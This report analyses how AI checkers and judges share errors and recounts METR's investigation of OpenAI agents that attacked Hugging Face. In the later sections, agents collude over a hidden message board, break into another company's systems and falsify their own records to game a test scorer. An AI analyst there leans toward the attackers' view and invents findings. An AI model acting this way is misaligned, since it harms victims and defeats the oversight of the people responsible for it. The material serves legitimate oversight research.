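
Clear signs appeared in 7.6% of turns but were visible in the written text in only 1.1%, so someone who read only the text would have missed about six out of seven. The internal method adds a lot to the written evidence but doesn't replace it, because it missed most of the turns in which the model openly wrote about a test (0.8% out of 1.1%).

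The same approach can reveal signs of rule-breaking and concealment as well as suspicion. According to *Section 4a* of these notes, these signs regularly appeared in internal readings while the model was doing something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of it.

Researchers can also intervene in the activity they measure. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness in one of its 2026 models and found that the model became more deceptive, with a larger increase than in recent earlier models. This is more direct evidence that test awareness affects behaviour than any count of suspicious thoughts. It isn't conclusive, because suppressing one signal may disturb others, and a model may misbehave partly because the intervention impaired it.

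Internal readings are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what a model has recognised. A developer that trained its models to produce reassuring readings could make those readings unreliable as evidence, just as penalising a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning unreliable. Taking the readings also requires access to the model's inner workings, which usually only its developer has. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic supplied both the model and the tools for reading it, and another AI model gave the score.

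## AI models checking AI models, and the errors they share

Some checker models return a grade, as did the judge that scored Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, and others return a warning when something looks wrong. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that human grading is slow and expensive and that graders disagree, while simple automatic measures miss much of an answer's meaning. Developers therefore use checker models to compare models, filter training data and supply the rewards that shape a model during training. When a checker is used in training, its mistakes can change the checked model as well as its grade.

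A checker may be a copy of the model it checks, a related model from the same developer, or a model from another developer. A copy has the same gaps in its knowledge, so if a model wrongly treats two chemicals as safe to mix, its copy will probably approve the answer. A related model may repeat the mistake too, because it was usually trained on much of the same data. A model from another developer has a better chance of catching the mistake, but it may also miss it, since developers train on much of the same public text. Copies and related models are convenient because the developer already has them and can keep its transcripts in-house. Outsiders sometimes rely on them too, as METR did when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst in its investigation at OpenAI.

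### What AI checkers do well

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the study that established the method, describes judges that pick the better of two answers and judges that score one answer at a time. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for 100. Scoring answers one at a time takes fewer judgments, but the scores may shift when someone replaces the judge. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), the 2023 study found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human graders over 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

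A judge's scores can be less precise than they look. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* also describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10 but could reliably separate only three levels, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. Anthropic's judge of test awareness used the same scale, with a cut-off at 6. If that judge has similar levels, the cut-off is sensible, but the difference between a 7 and a 9 means little.

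The main argument for AI checkers is still that models produce too much for people to check, so without them most of it would realistically go unchecked. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for security incidents. At five minutes each, one person would need about 430 years of full-time work to read them.

Automated checks can also catch what people miss. When peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating, the graders flagged some runs that looked honest. peralice skimmed the runs, found the model's account of its solutions convincing, and suspected bugs in the graders. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, and that the difference mattered. This is one incident, and it supports automated checking in general more than checking by AI models in particular. But simpler programs make mistakes too. *When Does Combining Language Models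 Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that an early grading program, which looked for the first letter of each answer, misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

An agreement rate of 80% doesn't show which cases make up the other 20%. A checker that makes mistakes on the same cases as the model it checks is much less useful than one that makes mistakes on different cases.

### Two checkers that each miss 10% of faults

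Suppose a developer has two checkers, and each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second checker also misses 10% of the faults that got past the first, so both miss 1%. More faults get through if both checkers find the same ones hard. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this:

Both miss = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

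Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. ρ is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers always miss the same faults. With two miss rates of 10%, the formula becomes 1% + ρ × 9%, so at a correlation of 0.25 both checkers miss 3.25% of faults. The second checker then catches about 67 of every 100 faults that get past the first, instead of the 90 it would catch if the misses were independent.

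Whatever the correlation, the result has to lie between two limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ both miss ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The share of faults that both checkers miss cannot exceed the better checker's miss rate, because the better checker missed all of those faults. In the example this limit is 10%, and at the limit the second checker adds nothing. The share can be as low as zero if the two miss rates add up to 100% or less, since each checker could catch everything the other missed. If the rates add up to more than 100%, some faults must escape both. For example, if one checker misses 70% of faults and the other misses 60%, at least 30% of faults escape both.

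| First checker misses | Second checker misses | Correlation | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.25 | 1.4% |

A more independent checker may not be a better choice if it misses more faults. If the developer replaces the second checker with one that misses 20% of faults but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first checker's, the rate at which both miss the same fault barely changes. Halving both checkers' miss rates cuts that joint rate by more than half, even if the correlation stays the same.

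An overseer can measure how correlated the checkers' errors are only if someone knows the right answers. The agreement rate alone isn't enough, because the checkers agree both when they are right and when they make the same mistake.

### Judges and the models that resemble them

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used questions with known answers to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

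CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on another 0.3%, for an expected agreement of 81.3%. If they actually give the same answer on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. CAPA can also use the probability a model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly favour different options still count as fairly similar.

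Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. They took the models' true accuracy from a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

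An AI judge without an answer key has only its own knowledge to go on, so it tends to approve the mistakes it would have made itself, even if it has nothing like loyalty to the model it is checking.

Models' mistakes also seem to become more alike as the models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The models are now old, and the researchers could not establish the cause, but the trend suggests that better checkers may not solve the problem of shared errors.

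Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard of 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

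On the Stanford leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. Strong models from rival companies may therefore share more of their mistakes than weaker models from a single company.

Kim and colleagues also had one model act as judge, using its answers as the key for grading the others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially related ones, and underrated stronger ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks a model right whenever their answers match. A model that answers all 100 correctly would score only 80, while a weaker model would get credit for any wrong answers it shares with the judge.

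| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 60 | 90 |
| Correct answers that match the judge's | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 9 | 4 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 81 |

The judge gives the weaker model credit for mistakes they share, and it cannot credit the stronger model for the 13 questions that only the stronger model got right. This is especially risky in dangerous-capability evaluations, because a developer that uses an older model to grade a new one may underrate the new model precisely where it outperforms the older one. Tests with outcomes that anyone can verify, such as whether the model took control of a network, avoid this problem.

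### Models that prefer their own work

Using a copy of a model to check it adds the risk that the copy will prefer its own kind of answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. All eight ranked their own answers higher than other judges ranked those same answers, including models whose answers rarely came first.

Hiding who wrote each answer did not reduce the bias. Revealing the names made it only about 8% smaller, when an increase was expected. Removing the marking criteria did not weaken the bias either, so better criteria look unlikely to eliminate it.

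*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every image-and-text judge it tested. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen also tended to favour one another, in nine of 12 comparisons. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater ability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

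Some of what looks like self-preference is ordinary error. A model that gets a maths problem wrong often cannot see the mistake, and it might be just as easily misled by another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using answers from other models of similar ability. Measured self-preference then fell by almost 99% on average on one set of maths problems, but on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, seven of 11 models still had a significant preference for their own answers. An overseer should avoid using a copy of a model to check that model, since the copy lets faults through whether it favours them or fails to recognise them.

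Even a model with no preference for its own work can misread results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks its staff do, and none met the standard it expects of employees. In an earlier round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. If a model made this mistake when analyzing a dangerous-capability evaluation, it would report weak elicitation as a lack of ability.

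### Reading the checkers' internal signals

Two models that give the same wrong answer might still differ internally, and one might contain signs of the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this idea on 15 downloadable models from five families. Pairs of models judged the same true and false claims from five datasets, and the researchers counted how often both accepted a false one. They took each model's verdict once from its answer and once from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

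The models answered "yes" too readily, so the researchers first adjusted the cut-off until answers and probes accepted the same number of claims. In their answers, both models then accepted 13.3% of false claims, while both probes accepted 9.1%. The formula for two checkers splits each figure into two parts.

| | Answers | Probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
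| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Both accept a false claim | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Average correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Nearly all the improvement is in the first row. The probes made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were at least as correlated as those in the answers. Even with probes, disagreement from the second model exposed only about 40% of the better model's errors.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled examples and gave the models no similar help with their answers. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. They judged fixed claims, whereas a checker usually reads another model's work. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's work.

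They also tried to find shared errors without an answer key, by pairing each claim with its opposite. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they certainly share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their verdicts are consistent and look correct. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this check could prove only 2–11%.

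### Checkers from different developers

Pairing models from different families made their errors less alike. With one type of probe, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so an overseer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

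In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) studied nine AI judges from seven model families and found that each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different companies. The correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.60, compared with an average of 0.39.

An overseer still has good reason to pick a checker from another company, because the developer has less control over it, even if that checker shares many of the model's unintended errors. A developer that supplies both models can choose the checker that raises the fewest alarms, or retrain the checker until it raises fewer.

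### Several checkers at once

Kohli's judges worked on 1,000 pairs of sentences at a time and decided, for example, whether the second sentence followed from the first. He estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similarly correlated judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

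The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed on the first dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it seems. Letting the judges reason before they answered raised the correlation.

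These sentence pairs are often ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a different test with fixed correct answers. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth four to six votes on the ambiguous pairs. That comparison favors people, because the answer key came from the same group.

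Knowing how often each pair of checkers fails together is not enough to work out how often all of them fail together. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of faults, and any two of them jointly miss 3%. All three might miss the same 3%, or there might be no fault that all three miss. Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. Voting cannot correct such failures, because none of the models gave the right answer. The exact rate is uncertain because it is based on only 17 failures.

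Chen also found that a varied group of models did better than one model used repeatedly when the models were equally good. Instead of taking a vote, an overseer can investigate whenever any checker raises an alarm. This catches at least as many faults as the best checker alone, but it can raise many more false alarms. If nine independent checkers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless outputs, together they flag 37%.

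### Cases with known answers

An overseer can measure a checker's error rates by running it on cases with known answers. Suppose it catches 80% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If it then flags 10% of a model's real work, the faulty share f satisfies 0.80 × f + 0.05 × (1 − f) = 0.10, so f is about 6.7%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both error rates in its estimates, and notes that most existing systems either treat the checker's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections.

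The correction works only if the checker makes errors at the same rate on the real work. If it catches 50% of a new model's faults, because it shares more of that model's mistakes, the same 10% flag rate means that 11.1% of the work is faulty. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating every combination of judge and model separately. A developer that releases a new model every few months would have to recalibrate each time.

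The known answers used to test a checker may also come from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of AI judges for computer code, human experts scored 15 of 54 reference cases, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The study acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model. It is also safer for the overseer to keep the reference cases, because a developer that had them could tune its checker to do well on those cases alone.

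### What people should read

People usually supply the known answers, so it matters which outputs they read. When there are millions of transcripts, people tend to read only the ones the checkers flag, which can reveal false alarms but not faults that all the checkers missed. To find those, they need to read a random sample of the outputs the checkers passed. If 1% of the passed outputs are faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output.

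Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that an AI judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human-labelled cases needed for a given precision. An overseer who would need 1,000 such cases without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge.

Rare faults are even harder to find by sampling. If one in 10,000 passed outputs is faulty, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including a fault, and an overseer would need to sample about 30,000 for a 95% chance. That fault rate may be far too high for the most serious kinds of misbehaviour.

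People can find more of the errors that AI checkers miss by starting with the claims the checkers were least sure about. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less confident probe was to rejecting them. In the top tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. This ranking requires access to the models' internal activity, and it would place a false claim near the bottom if both probes accepted it with confidence.

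## METR's investigation at OpenAI, done with OpenAI's data and model

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers investigated why hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked another company. OpenAI supplied the records of the attack and an AI model that had taken part in it, which the researchers used to read most of the records.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved in the way the test requires, and agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

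About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent started the board and later passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which assigned jobs to the others. Roughly 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

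Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how ExploitGym would score them. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer reached the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

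### What OpenAI supplied and decided

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. They took no payment, but OpenAI still influenced all four of the things an overseen party may control.

| | What OpenAI supplied or decided | What the investigators could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
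| Instrument | GPT-5.6 Sol, with free credits worth about $400,000 | Decide what Sol should look for, and write its instructions |
| Raw data | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board | Ask for more, but not search OpenAI's systems themselves |
| Conditions and scope | Dates from 26 June to 13 July, and the length of each visit | Agree seven questions with OpenAI, and choose their methods |
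| Publication | Right to remove any non-public information, and to comment on drafts | Describe the terms, and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important |

METR had just set out what such an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder, METR wanted to know what motives lay behind serious misbehaviour and how training had produced them. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. That question was reasonable, given the impossible tasks, but of the seven it was the most likely to shift attention from the models to the test.

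The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had conducted its own investigation. The three researchers could therefore report what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not what had caused the behaviour or why nobody had stopped it.

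METR's investigators also could not run the main model involved. About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant that the investigators could not rerun the model in the same situation with one thing changed, as peralice did with Claude Fable 5.2. They had to infer its motives from what it had written at the time.

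OpenAI used its right to redact to limit the public report to thirty quotations from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators' private report had quoted more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. They stated on the first page that, except where the text said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but the statement comes from people outside the company who had seen the full text.

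### Why a participant did the reading

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if they had averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to finish all 1,300. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators run 400 million tokens a minute through its models, enough to process that much text in just over three minutes.

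They therefore had Sol agents, often each managing many others, search the transcripts and pick out passages for people to read. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could check properly in six days. A longer visit would have helped them check the analysis, but it would not have let them read all the transcripts themselves. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, treats it as a paradox that people may need AI to investigate AI.

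The choice of Sol is harder to justify than the choice to use AI. The model's safeguards against hacking initially interfered with the analysis, and OpenAI had to switch them off for the investigators. Forlini (2026) reported that Hugging Face had a similar problem when it tried to use American models to defend itself, and turned to a Chinese open model instead. An open model could in principle have read OpenAI's transcripts on OpenAI's own machines. It might have been less capable, and it would probably have shared some of Sol's errors, as models from different developers often do. But it would not have taken part in the attack, and OpenAI would not have built it.

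### What Sol got wrong

The investigators caught several mistakes, some of them late. One Sol agent left a large amount of data out of a figure for an early draft. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol's first search for deception missed the agents' tampering with their own records, and a later search aimed at tampering still overlooked some of it, including a case involving the agent that had founded the message board.

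Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second Sol agent review the case, and its account was further from the truth. It suggested that the first Sol agent might have overstated the problem, since the attacking agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board.

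Wijk and colleagues did not notice Sol lying, but they could not rule out that it had "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture", and they were not confident that they would have caught it. They were worried because Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to do the same again.

If Sol's bias mostly favoured the agents, some findings are more reliable than others. Sol found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, and none that did so. This is fairly believable, because a bias in the agents' favour would have made Sol quick to report a warning. The investigators also reported that when agents reasoned about tampering with their transcripts, they wanted to fool the automated scorer and not people. This finding is weaker, because Sol might well have described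 agents with worse motives in the same way. Sol may also have exaggerated how impressive and well organised the agents were, so its accounts of clever teamwork call for some caution too.

The episode is better evidence against relying on Sol's conclusions without other checks than against using AI to counter rogue AI. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but nobody had the time, and they considered the same investigation completely infeasible without AI. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the idea of countering rogue AI with other AI had come up short in a real-world test.

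### Tracing messages back to transcripts

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they needed another way to check whether the company had given them all the relevant transcripts. Their best check was to compare the messages on the board with the transcripts. Each message should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it, so if a message had no author in the transcripts, the set was incomplete.

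| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | 150,000, then 1.2 million on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Transcripts covered about 30% of the activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity |

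The check had its greatest effect after the second visit. The investigators had drawn 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and could identify who wrote only three of those 15. OpenAI searched further and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack, and the result suggested that the transcripts it had supplied contained roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of specific steps in the break-in.

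OpenAI had earlier turned down a request for broader data, saying that reconstructing it would take too long. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the set consisted of every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the message board, a rule that leaves a company much less room to choose what outsiders see. The fuller set also changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on this third visit that some agents had successfully tampered with their records.

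The investigators repeated the test on the final set of transcripts with 100 new random messages. Sol found the exact action that had written 93 of them, and traced another six to an agent or its automated script without finding the exact moment. It could not trace the remaining message. If the transcripts had covered the agents behind only 95% of messages, a result this good would have had less than a 4% chance. The test therefore suggests that hardly any of the agents on the board were missing from the transcripts.

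Sol did the tracing, but even an unreliable assistant is suitable for this task, because a person can look up the passage it claims to have found. The comparison also made selective disclosure harder. OpenAI could have hidden an important agent only by both withholding the agent's transcript and removing its messages from the board. But the test could not detect agents that communicated only through other channels. The investigators found several such channels, and their searches suggested that these carried a small minority of the traffic.

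About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, so even a complete set of records would include false ones. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but this is only partly reassuring because a successful falsification would be hard to spot. The investigators argued that if agents had managed anything more ambitious, some moderately severe cases should have turned up too, and none did. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a search done mostly by Sol.

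The message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but never saw one succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out.

### Times, interviews and reading by hand

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by checking a computer's clock. To test the method, they hid known times one by one, about 139,000 in all, and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

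That test favoured stretches with many known times, so they also picked 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the exact times. The times read directly from the transcripts were right to within seconds, and the estimated times to within a few minutes. This is accurate enough to support their account of which discovery led to which, because the main steps of the attack came hours apart. The times do not show why the agents took those steps.

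Interviews with nine OpenAI researchers mainly helped the investigators understand how the company had put the data together. One researcher also mentioned that training had taught the agents to work with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they followed instructions from the message board. The investigators could not pursue this because training was out of scope.

METR's investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with excerpts from many transcripts. Sol usually chose the excerpts, though some were chosen at random, so this reading can establish that an agent really wrote a quoted passage, but not how typical the passage is. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's classification of the transcripts, not on people reading 700 of them.

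The only major records that OpenAI did not supply were those of the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first noticed the intrusion with AI-assisted detection, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face also reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. Its records can confirm what happened to its own systems but contain nothing about what the agents were thinking.

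### How independent the investigation was

Critics objected that the terms ruled out real independence. OpenAI had set the dates and could cut the text, and the investigators depended on its goodwill for access to any future incident. Critics argued that no other industry would call this arrangement independent, and that OpenAI got credit for an outside investigation without the scrutiny. They also pointed out that using Sol would fail when models really are working together against the people who check them, which is the case that matters most.

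Wijk and colleagues wrote in the report that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They said this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. But they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions, and praised OpenAI for answering their questions and sharing more data.

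The admission is candid, but it partly supports the critics, because readers cannot tell which judgment calls METR made differently because it needed to be invited back. A report can be accurate in every sentence and still be gentler than it would have been without that incentive. The auditors in Gujarat had a much stronger incentive of the same kind, since the plants they checked also paid them.

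Although OpenAI had the right to edit the report, Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) found it far more revealing than OpenAI's own account, which had mostly confirmed what was already known. Cotra was also free to give her personal opinion on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, where she called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

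The objection to the scope is stronger, because the investigators had agreed not to ask certain questions and could not answer them by working more carefully. They could correct for missing transcripts by asking for more, and could warn readers about Sol.

### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It had 37 pages and the investigators' report had 91, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's report covers some of what the agreement had excluded. It drew on the investigators' work, but they had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims. Where the two reports agree, they only weakly confirm each other, because they rely on largely the same records.

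OpenAI traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training that could not get the files they needed began leaving notes for one another. By 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed the internet access and the use of a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

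In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the software service that hosted the board. After discovering that someone had gained administrator control of the service, OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to the report, leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and connected the activity to the attack the next day.

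OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have triggered a faster response. This is believable, but it is OpenAI's account of its own conduct. The security firm CrowdStrike, which OpenAI had engaged as an adviser, helped validate key findings. METR and Redwood could not examine why staff let the June run continue, or how agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

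The two reports are hard to reconcile on the first ten days of the agreed period. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new copy of the service and, by its account, erased the old message board. OpenAI assured them that they were not missing any critical steps, but its own report describes agents using their administrator control from 26 June to 4 July and sharing credentials on the board. This activity may not have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company has been able to check. According to the same report, OpenAI preserved the old service's storage, so some of the missing messages may still exist.

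## The terms on which outsiders examine AI developers

OpenAI chose the dates of the Hugging Face investigation, helped set its questions and could cut text from the public report. Each of these terms can change what readers learn. Outsiders usually have to accept such terms to see a developer's unreleased models or internal records, because the developer can refuse access.

### METR's report on four companies

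METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, gives an unusually full account of the terms METR worked under. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined the companies rather than a particular release, so it could cover models that the public might never use.

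METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means to do harm, whether they might have a motive, and whether the safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

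None of the four companies could veto the report. METR had previously needed companies' approval for some of its evaluation reports. This time it wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. A company could also leave the exercise silently until it had approved any of that information for publication. METR sent everyone a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to comments. The companies therefore had a lot of control over the evidence readers could see, though little over METR's conclusions.

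### Access and scope

An evaluator who sees only a finished model can measure how it behaves but often can't tell why. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4 and lets the testers apply their own methods, but these pre-release tests reveal little about how the company trains the model or uses it internally. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier. OpenAI's own account supports this, since it traces the behaviour to agents in training in May.

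Training records can also reveal a trend. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's model o3, which wrote about being evaluated in 2% of cases at one point in its training for general ability and in over 20% later. An evaluator with only the last checkpoint would have found the higher rate without learning that training had raised it tenfold. Signs of scheming can appear partway through training and then vanish from the written reasoning, so that the finished model looks better than the earlier version without being safer.

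Whoever sets the scope of an evaluation can influence the result without altering the evidence. Suppose a developer has done 20 training runs and its models learned to deceive in two of them. An evaluator who examines one run at random has a 90% chance of seeing one without deception. If the developer picks the run, it can guarantee that outcome. The evaluator would honestly report finding no deception, and readers could interpret that report only if they knew how many runs there were and who chose the one examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures and adjust the scope as issues emerge, instead of validating an approach the company has selected.

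The developer may also have a say in who evaluates it. Under one of its 2026 agreements, OpenAI reviews and approves each member of the outside team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Countries have a similar say over individual IAEA inspectors. The screening is sensible for people who will handle secrets, but a developer could also use it to keep out a known critic.

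### Payment and goodwill

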